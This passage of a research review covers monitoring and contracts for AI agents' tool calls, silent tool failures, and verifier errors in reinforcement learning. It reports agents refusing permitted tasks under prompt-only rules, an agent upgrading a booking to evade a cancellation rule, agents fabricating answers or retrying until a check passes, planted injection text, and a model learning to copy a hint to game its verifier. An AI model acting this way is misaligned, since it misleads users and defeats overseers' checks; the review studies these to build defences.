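The second row shows prompt-only assurance, and the last shows code-checked assurance. Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, and it completed only 18% of the permitted tasks with ten or more rules. The results of prompting also depended heavily on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini, prompting blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The smaller model completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent too (68%), since a monitor can't make an agent more capable.

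The 98% figure may overstate how much of the procedures the contracts cover. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from 23 models, and the contracts caught only 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. They attribute almost all of the misses to rules that no contract covered.

Another test used recordings of agents that had read text planted by an attacker in a tool's output. The contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, they relied on the benchmark's own reference solutions to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate, and a company would not have such solutions for its customers' requests. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls can't detect them. In some, for instance, the planted text only distracted the agent from its task.

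### Checking the plan before the first call

Blocking a bad call can leave an agent stuck. For example, the agent may cancel a customer's old booking and then find that it isn't allowed to make the new one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these situations by making the model write a plan, which a program verifies before the agent calls any tool.

Every tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result, and the company's policy becomes a set of formulas about sequences of calls. One airline policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking, provided that the customer hasn't already flown part of it. Suppose the model produces this plan:

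1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

For each tool call, the verifier checks that the precondition follows from the postconditions of the earlier tools and the conditions on the branch taken. This is Hoare's rule for programs that run in sequence. The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck. The branches "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case, but if the first were "less than 24", the agent would have no next step at exactly 24 hours.

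Finally, it checks the policy on every path through the plan. The rule about flights already flown becomes:

for every cancellation, there is an earlier flown-status check on the same reservation, and that check confirmed that no flight had been flown.

The plan contains a path with a cancellation but no such check, so the verifier rejects the plan and reports which rule failed. The model then revises it, with up to eight retries.

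Because long plans are harder to get right, the researchers supplied verified sub-plans, each with its own contract, for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. When the model could call these like tools, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write the whole plan itself.

The model may depart from a correct plan when carrying it out, so SOTERIA also has a run-time monitor that checks each proposed call against the same rules and blocks violations. The agent can then see from the plan which steps are still available. If a tool's result breaks the tool's postcondition, SOTERIA aborts the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition. SOTERIA doesn't detect wrong results that satisfy the postcondition.

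The tests covered 207 tasks and four models. The airline and retail tasks came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and the others from Toolathlon, which has long tasks involving files, documents and the command line. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, were:

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
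| Completed without SOTERIA | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without SOTERIA and without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with SOTERIA | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Runs with a violation, without SOTERIA | 18.0% | 12.3% | 44.2% |
| Runs with a violation, with SOTERIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost per task without SOTERIA | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with SOTERIA | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

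On the customer-service tasks, the plans helped the agent as well as restraining it. Without them, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then passed the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, SOTERIA lowered the number of completed tasks from 13 to 8 for Opus and from 7 to 4 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though more of the remaining completions followed the rules. The conversations cost more because the model writes a new plan at each turn. For Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, the cost rose from 2 cents to 13.

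The researchers counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should produce a count of zero. The reported count of zero shows that the software works as designed, but neither the monitor nor the count will reveal a formula that misstates the policy.

The monitor also prevented more violations than the proofs did. On the airline tasks, adding verification to an unverified plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini, and it hardly changed task success. Adding the monitor brought the count to zero for both models. In five repeated runs with a smaller budget for replanning, SOTERIA completed an average of 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a monitor with no plan. The confidence intervals overlapped, so SOTERIA's advantage in task success over a good monitor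 is uncertain for the model used in these runs.

### Who writes the contracts, and what they leave out

Both systems are only as good as their rules, which someone has to write. According to He and colleagues, this work is modest. It took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model wrote the first drafts, people compared them with the policy clause by clause, and the finished set was used for every task in that domain. Xiao and colleagues also draft rules with a model, which fills in templates from a fixed vocabulary. Their system translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review and checks for conflicting rules. Neither team claims that a model can yet write the rules reliably without human review.

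A few hours is little time for a company that handles thousands of requests, but real policies are likely to be longer and less tidy than those in a benchmark. Weng and colleagues recommend that developers start with outputs that determine the program's next step, feed into its data or run as code, because all nine of the most severe faults they found involved such outputs.

Human review doesn't catch every error, however. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones only while auditing their results. Their published rules also leave a gap. In one airline run without SOTERIA, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it qualified for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their cancellation formulas require only an earlier lookup that shows business class and a check that no flight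 has been flown. An agent could satisfy both by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and checking the flown status. A formula could forbid this workaround, but its writer would have to anticipate it.

Other requirements are hard to express as formulas. The retail policy accepts only two reasons for cancelling an order, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake". A monitor can check that the agent entered one of these phrases, but not that the customer meant it. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and say that harms that depend on meaning need a separate content check. SOTERIA lets a plan leave a judgment to a language model and attach a condition to the answer. For instance, the model might choose the most suitable flights while the program checks that each has enough seats. This division is sensible, but the requirement that the flights be suitable is still stated only in the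 prompt.

Formulas also count every breach equally unless someone ranks the breaches. When Xiao and colleagues applied their contracts to recorded τ²-bench runs, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 19% to 59% of the tasks in all four attempts without a violation.

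## Tools that return a wrong value and report success

Contracts on tool calls mostly guard against mistakes by the language model. But the model also relies on its tools, and a tool can report success while returning a wrong value.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) tested five language models on 300 arithmetic problems, each shown with a wrong answer that supposedly came from a calculator. For (2 + 3) × 5, that answer might be 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and they were usually far less accurate than with no calculator.

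Telling the models that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, though GPT-4's rose only from 86% to 89%. But these models could do much of the arithmetic themselves, whereas an agent that asks a database how many samples meet two conditions usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks with simulated services, such as a file system and a travel booking site. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways: it timed out, the tool had disappeared, the tool rejected a parameter, or the call reported success but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, then read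 what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| A correct result | 26.8% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| An explicit error | 91.3% |

The 58.8% is too high as a measure of detection, because the agents also complained about 26.8% of the correct results. If they made baseless complaints at the same rate in faulty trials, they detected only about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44% of the wrong values. By the same calculation, they detected 88% of the explicit errors.

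Models trained to reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but did not recover from faults more often. This comparison rests on three pairs of models, one of which sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. For one pair, Kraishan also added an instruction to check every tool result briefly, which hardly changed how often the models detected wrong values (60.6% without it, 59.6% with it). The warning about the calculator may have worked better because the models that received it had only one result to judge and no plan to carry out.

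Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) controlled the comparison more tightly in *RITE*. They recorded the tool calls of nine workflows from a working e-commerce platform. Each of their 167 test units stops a recording at one value and comes in three versions, which supply the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. The agent then takes over and tries to answer the user's question. In one illustration, a user watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the profile tool labels the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

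| Version | Tasks completed, range over ten models | Fault noticed, range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6–82.7% | – |
| Explicit failure | 50.7–56.4% | 46.8–59.4% |
| Plausible wrong value | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Agents that noticed a wrong value often still failed the task. Those that then called the source tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that did not. Some obtained usable evidence and then lost it, for instance by merging two topics when the task was to choose one. When Zhang and colleagues had three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it, all three noticed more errors but completed few or no extra tasks.

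Agents noticed wrong numbers in 34.2% of cases, but noticed categories that were too broad or too narrow in only 9.9%. A wrong category may look odd only to someone who remembers the rest of the user's profile.

### Invented answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often a fault leads to a confident wrong answer. The researchers had agents work with real files and databases and a local web server, then compared the final answers with known correct ones. Across 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault, the share of wrong answers stated as fact ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

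The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the agent lacked permission to read a file, it invented an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure or gave no answer in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agent invented an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one run, it received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

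Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the tool's response caused the invented answers by varying only what the tool returned at the same point. Partial data led to invented answers in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8% and an explicit refusal in 16.0%. An instruction never to invent values reduced the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data.

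The researchers also built a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code. It lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data fell only to 32.1%. One check compares the figures in an answer with the tools' outputs. The total of an incomplete table passes this check because it is correct for the rows the agent received.

### Why the rates differ

The three studies of 2026 used different faults and counted different things:

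| Study | Fault | Result of repeating the call | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | One error or altered value | Usually the correct value | The agent treats the result as a problem |
| Zhang and colleagues | One business value replaced or made unavailable | The correct value, if the call was in the recordings | The agent identifies the anomaly and acts on it |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Nine kinds, most of them visible errors | Success half the time for temporary faults, otherwise the same fault | The final answer is wrong and stated as fact |

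Their results for explicit errors show how much the definition matters. Agents in Kraishan's study treated 91.3% of these errors as a problem, but the best model in RITE noticed only 59.4%, even though error messages are easy to recognize. RITE defines noticing more strictly, and its agents continued from a history of calls they had not made. These differences probably also explain part of the gap between 58.8% and the 20.8–33.6% for wrong values.

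Kaynar and colleagues' rate of invented answers across all faults is fairly low because most of their faults produced a visible error, and an agent that admits failure does not count as inventing an answer. The studies also differ in how much a wrong value affected the task. In Kraishan's study, a wrong value hardly changed the final state of the simulated services, because the agent often only reported the value to the user. Zhang and colleagues wrote each question so that the correct answer depended on the altered value, and the wrong value roughly halved the success rate.

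### Where information disappears

ToolUniverse connects AI agents to scientific databases. Each database's data passes through its API, the interface that other programs use, and then through a wrapper, a small program that adapts the API for agents. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) traced where information is lost along this path. They had an AI agent compare each database's documentation and website with its API and wrapper, and test the suspected gaps. People then checked 198 test cases for 15 databases and confirmed 91 failures.

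The API caused 52 of these failures and the wrapper caused 25. For example, AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows predicted antimicrobial activity on its website but omits it from its API. ClinVar's API reports which laboratory submissions contribute to the overall classification of a genetic variant, but the wrapper drops this field. Neither tool's output gives an agent any sign that the missing information exists.

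Sometimes the agent received all the data but misread them. ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on gene regulation, gives scores equal to −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q measures statistical significance and a smaller Q means stronger evidence. A score of 50 means that Q is 0.00001. The agent instead described the score as a general measure of confidence.

Singh and colleagues chose databases where they already suspected problems, then tested for those problems, so these proportions are not failure rates for scientific tools in general. They warn against treating the figures as representative.

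### The layers of an output contract

Suppose an agent is planning a delivery, and a route tool returns 12.4 with no unit. A type check passes because 12.4 is a decimal number. The agent treats the figure as kilometres, but it also has the coordinates of both addresses, which are 15 kilometres apart in a straight line. No route can be shorter than the straight line, so the figure cannot be in kilometres. If it is in miles, the route is about 20 kilometres long, which is possible.

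This doesn't prove that the unit is miles. The value could be in nautical miles, which would make the route 23 kilometres, or the tool might have calculated a route to the wrong address. The rule also misses the same mistake on a winding road. If the true route is 30 kilometres, the tool returns 18.6, which passes because it is more than 15. The rule catches miles mistaken for kilometres only if the route is less than 1.609 times as long as the straight line.

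A fuller contract for the tool's output has several layers. Some can go in an output schema, a schema for the tool's results:

| Layer | Condition for the route tool | What an output schema can express |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The distance is a number | All of it |
| Unit | The distance is in kilometres | A required label, but not whether the label is true |
| Range | The distance is between 0 and 2,000 | All of it |
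| Freshness | The traffic data are less than ten minutes old | A required timestamp, but not its age |
| Completeness | There is a distance for every leg of the trip | Required fields and a minimum number of items, but not a match with the number of legs requested |
| Relations between results | The route is at least as long as the straight line | No comparison of two results |

The last column describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2025) shows that support for structured tool output arrived in the June 2025 revision. SEP-2106, a later Model Context Protocol proposal that has reached "Final" status, allows output schemas to use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, a standard language for describing data. The table assumes that the revision dated 28 July 2026, for which Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*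 gives the message formats in Python, follows that proposal. A schema for the route tool might be:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["distance", "unit", "computed_at"],
  "properties": {
    "distance": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 2000},
    "unit": {"const": "km"},
    "computed_at": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
  }
}
```

This schema rejects a bare 12.4 because the unit is missing. It accepts 12.4 labelled "km" even if the tool calculated miles. A label in the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster file could have been wrong in the same way. JSON Schema supports conditions, so a developer could set the maximum at 2,000 for "km" and 1,243 for "miles". But its standard keywords cannot compare two numbers in a result, or check a result against the current time or another tool's output, so the harness needs ordinary code for those checks.

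Outdated values are especially hard for an agent to detect on its own. Zhang and colleagues left them out of RITE because an agent can't recognise them without earlier or dated evidence. A timestamp would supply some of that evidence if it records when the data was last updated, not when the tool replied.

### Silent failures in 15 research APIs

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a test of 15 public research APIs. The test sent each API an unfiltered query, the same query with a correct filter, and versions with a plausible but wrong name for the filter. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status code 200, which means success. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225. The other five APIs rejected the wrong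 names with an error.

Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test also silently returned fewer records than requested, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one of these faults.

Under Meyer's rule, the caller is to blame for a misspelled filter, but an API that ignores the misspelling gives the caller no way to discover it. Dip and colleagues therefore advise developers to make their APIs reject unknown parameters and report when a page of results has been cut short. This would be the simplest remedy, but someone building an agent can't change a public database's API.

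### Obtaining and checking invariants

Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness and checks results against invariants, which are conditions that every correct result satisfies. Some invariants follow from the meaning of the operation. If an agent counts the tumour samples that passed quality control, for example, a correct database must satisfy

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour).

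The harness sends the two extra queries itself, and repeats the test for each condition in the original query. A query with three conditions therefore needs up to six extra queries. Suppose that there are 120 tumour samples and 90 of them passed:

| Behaviour of the database | Tumour and passed | Tumour and not passed | Tumour | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 30 | 120 | Passes |
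| Ignores the quality filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails, and 120 is wrong |
| Also counts ten samples marked "passed with warnings" | 100 | 20 | 120 | Passes, although 100 is wrong |
| Ignores the word "not" | 90 | 90 | 120 | Fails, although 90 is right |
| Leaves five samples with no quality status out of both groups | 90 | 25 | 120 | Fails, although 90 is right |

The check can therefore prove that something is inconsistent, but not always that the reported number is wrong.

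Other exact checks need less work. If the result is a list, every record must satisfy the filter and none may appear twice. If the API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness can reject any parameter name not on that list before it sends the query. It can also repeat a query with a different filter value, since an unchanged count suggests that the API ignored the filter. This last check caught 26 of the 28 filter names that the real APIs had ignored.

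Where no exact rule exists, SilentGuard learns conditions from correct responses, such as that a price is positive or that one date comes before another. Some of these conditions will have held only by coincidence. If a condition held in n examples, the system estimates its false-alarm rate as 1 / (n + 2), so the estimate falls to 1% after 98 examples.

When a result fails a check, the harness repeats the call once. If the second result also fails, the harness withholds the value when the check's estimated false-alarm rate is at most 1%, and otherwise shows the value with a warning. The harness sets this rate to zero for exact checks. None of the learned conditions in the experiments had enough examples to justify withholding a value.

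### Why warnings alone failed

Dip and colleagues compared ways of using a failed check on their own benchmark, a simulated catalogue of 400 records with deliberately added faults. The 36 tasks ask how many records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a number, and repeating the query gives the same wrong number. The next table therefore does not show how often agents fail on the 15 public APIs. It gives averages for seven open-weight models:

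| Method | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, but no check | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Abstaining here means answering that the count cannot be determined. A warning without permission to abstain barely helped, although the agents had evidently understood it. With an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on tasks without a fault to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. The agents gave a number by default, and wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2% once the prompt allowed them to abstain.

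Permission worked better for some models than others, and wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59%. It was useless without the check, because the agents couldn't tell which counts to distrust.

An experiment with a language model as judge separates the evidence from the enforcement:

| | Judge only advises the agent | Harness blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the response | 71.7% wrong | 70.8% wrong |
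| Judge also sees the extra queries | 71.2% wrong | 6.1% wrong |

Blocking on the judge's opinion had almost no effect when the judge saw only the response, because a well-formed wrong count looks like a correct one. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had the same difficulty with incomplete tables. The extra queries supply the missing evidence, but the agent often disregards it if the judge can only advise.

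Three newer OpenAI models responded differently to a warning alone. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave slightly more wrong answers with the warning (63.2%) than without it (59.0%). With SilentGuard, the rate of wrong answers was at most 1.4% for each of the three. Dip and colleagues added these runs after the planned experiments and can't release the logs, so these results are weaker evidence than those from open models. Still, they suggest that whether a warning is enough depends heavily on the model.

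This is a good reason to have the harness enforce exact checks. Doing so moves the rule against using a failed result from what Weng and colleagues call prompt-only assurance to code-checked assurance. A developer can then replace the model without checking whether the new one heeds warnings.

When one version of the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible to the agent, wrong answers rose to 8.8%. In about half of these, the agent had kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question. SilentGuard hides the failed count and accepts a passing count only if its query has at least as many conditions as any other in the run.

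### What enforcement costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When the simulated catalogue had a fault, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of this drop probably comes from the database that ignores "not", because the agents' original count is usually right in that case. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong. Without it, the agents would answer 90% of all tasks, and 24.6% of their answers would be wrong.

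Whether SilentGuard is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c. Per 100 tasks with a fault, agents score 16.4 − 74.0c without a check and 2.4 − 1.7c with SilentGuard, so SilentGuard does better if c is above 0.19. SilentGuard is harder to justify for tasks that ask for a list of records. On new kinds of fault, it reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1% and wrong ones from 37.8% to 11.5%, so it does better only if c is above about 1.9.

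Automatic repair keeps more answers. One version of the harness recalculated a failed count in another way and got 57.3% right on the faults it was designed for. But on six new kinds of fault, it marked 49 wrong counts as verified. Users have less reason to check an answer marked "verified" than to follow up when they get no answer.

Sending every call twice works better than SilentGuard when a fault is brief. On a separate benchmark, repeated calls completed 60.4% of the tasks in which only a tool's first call went wrong, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But repetition doesn't help when a database ignores the same filter every time, and it can duplicate a booking or a payment.

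### False alarms and faults that no check covers

On real APIs, the count check raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers. If those answers are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, because a 6% rate would produce no alarms about 5% of the time (0.94^49 ≈ 0.05). Correct answers can also fail the check when totals are estimates or change between two queries. Changing totals can hide faults too. In a test with wrongly formatted dates, four wrong answers passed the check that swaps filter values because the database had changed slightly between queries.

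The six new kinds of fault show both weaknesses. The researchers wrote them after fixing the design and ran 216 tasks through the harness without an agent. The harness withheld 122 counts, of which 79 were wrong and 43 were right. It released another 53 wrong counts in which the check had detected no problem. For example, a database that matches word stems instead of whole words can give wrong answers that agree with one another.

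The count check also contributed little on real APIs. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine of them, with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and rejecting parameters that the API does not list reduced it to 21.0% on its own. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70%, because the agents could often find the right name once they received an error.

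Most of the remaining errors came from APIs where the filter is written into the search text, such as "human[orgn]", instead of passed as a separate parameter. The researchers repeated 60 of the queries behind wrong answers and found that the count check would have caught only eight. In 14 cases the agent had left out one of the user's conditions. In the other 38 it had sent a query that meant something different from the user's request, for instance by searching for a plain word instead of a specific field, and the API had returned results consistent with that query. Detecting these errors would require comparing the query with the user's request.

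## Test suites and answer checkers as reward signals

Developers train language models on programming and mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program called the verifier determines which answers earn reward. The verifier usually runs a test suite for code and compares the final answer with a stored one for mathematics. The training relies on the assumption that an answer that passes is correct. A wrong verdict during training can change the model itself, whereas a wrong value from a tool misleads an agent during one task.

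### From a verdict to a learning signal

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and describe the usual procedure. For each task, the model generates a group of G answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward to get each answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G.

The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. GRPO, the most common algorithm of this kind, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign.

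Suppose the model writes eight programs and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct program has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight got the same reward, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task.

A verifier's guarantee fails if it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. The probabilities of these errors are the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate ρ⁻, respectively. The errors of mathematical answer checkers are mostly rejections of correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and the checker had most often rejected them because it failed to recognise their language, format or notation. Test suites more often accept wrong answers, because a few tests cannot cover every input.

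### Errors that depend only on correctness

The mathematics is simple if the verifier errs at random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

E[r] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) c.

The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. This leaves the advantage that a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

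If ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.3, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In the group of eight, this factor shrinks the expected advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.45 and −0.15. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If the factor is 0, it learns nothing, and if the factor is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. This scaling is exact when the program only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

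Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a factor of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. At 50%, where the factor is 0, it did not learn. But a second model collapsed with only 30% of the questions flipped, although under the formula it should only have learned more slowly.

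### When the same error passes every time

Test suites rarely make random errors, since a suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time. Suppose that two of the eight programs are correct and one of the six wrong ones also passes. The mean reward is then 3/8 = 0.375, and the wrong program's reward is 0.625 above the mean, the same as for the correct ones.

The next table compares this with a verifier that accepts each wrong program at random with probability 1/6:

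| Verifier | Correct programs (2) | Wrong program that passes (1) | Other wrong programs (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Random errors, on average | +0.625 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Persistent error | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |

The last two rows have the same false-positive rate and the same average advantage for the six wrong programs. Random errors reward a different wrong program each time, so their effect averages out over many groups, whereas the persistent error always rewards the same one. If that program is the only one in its group to pass, its advantage rises to +0.875 and the model gets no training signal toward writing a correct program.

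### An experiment with leaky tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much such errors harm training. The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems, and a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. One version of the model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the training settings and the amount of computation. Zhang decided what would count as a meaningful difference, then trained each version five times for 400 steps.

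The original tests let some incorrect solutions pass, and the model trained on them earned 8.37 points more reward than the model trained on the stricter tests. But on 292 new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). The 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set.

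Neither version improved much, however. The gains were 2.3–2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6–1.7 points on a second collection, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large absolute loss than against a large relative one.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests were often at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task did not allow. Programs that failed the extra tests made up about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training (another passage of the paper gives 8.8%). The share also did not grow when Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes,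 so training with the leaky tests seems to have left existing errors uncorrected rather than introduced new ones.

A simple audit before training also identified the tasks where suspect programs would be common. Zhang generated 16 programs per task and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In training, suspect programs made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

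### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, reached a less reassuring result. They studied accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and assumed that it accepts every correct answer. Let p be the probability that an answer passes and q the share of passing answers that are wrong. Training raises p, but the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average reward goes up and the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

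p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Moya and colleagues also derived when q grows. Let g, h and n be the average directions in which the weights must move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth. In a simplified simulation, correctness rose when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

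They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the end of the answer, and every prompt contained a hint that the model could copy to pass without doing the task. After 20 rounds of training, 99.4% of its answers to new problems passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

Several differences could reconcile this collapse with Zhang's small effect:

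| | Zhang | Moya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among those that pass at the start | At most about 15%, and perhaps half that | About half, because the model had first been trained on such a mixture |
| How wrong answers pass | Different mistakes on different tasks | One shortcut that works on every task |
| Effect of training on correctness | Slight improvement | Near-total loss |

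The first difference fits the simulation, where a starting share of 0.1 did no harm. The second fits the formula. A program with an ordinary mistake is often very similar to a correct one, so h and g may be nearly the same, which makes both terms close to zero. Copying a hint differs from working out the answer, and the model can learn it once and use it everywhere.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment that supports this explanation. When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, training reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the flaw raised an answer's chance of reward, multiplied by how often the model initially triggered it.

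No study has varied all these factors on realistic programming tasks. Zhang's models were also small, and a more capable model might find shortcuts that these did not. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence is narrow.

### Testing a verifier before training

Before training, engineers can fuzz the verifier by automatically generating many unusual inputs and looking for wrong answers that it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated answers with known faults and gave each one to two versions of a verifier, one deliberately faulty and one stricter. An answer that only the faulty version accepts points to a specific check missing from that version.

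| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty version | Accepted by the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls in JSON | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray planted the bugs and chose the mix of wrong answers, so these percentages don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. The effect of each repair is more informative. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining errors.

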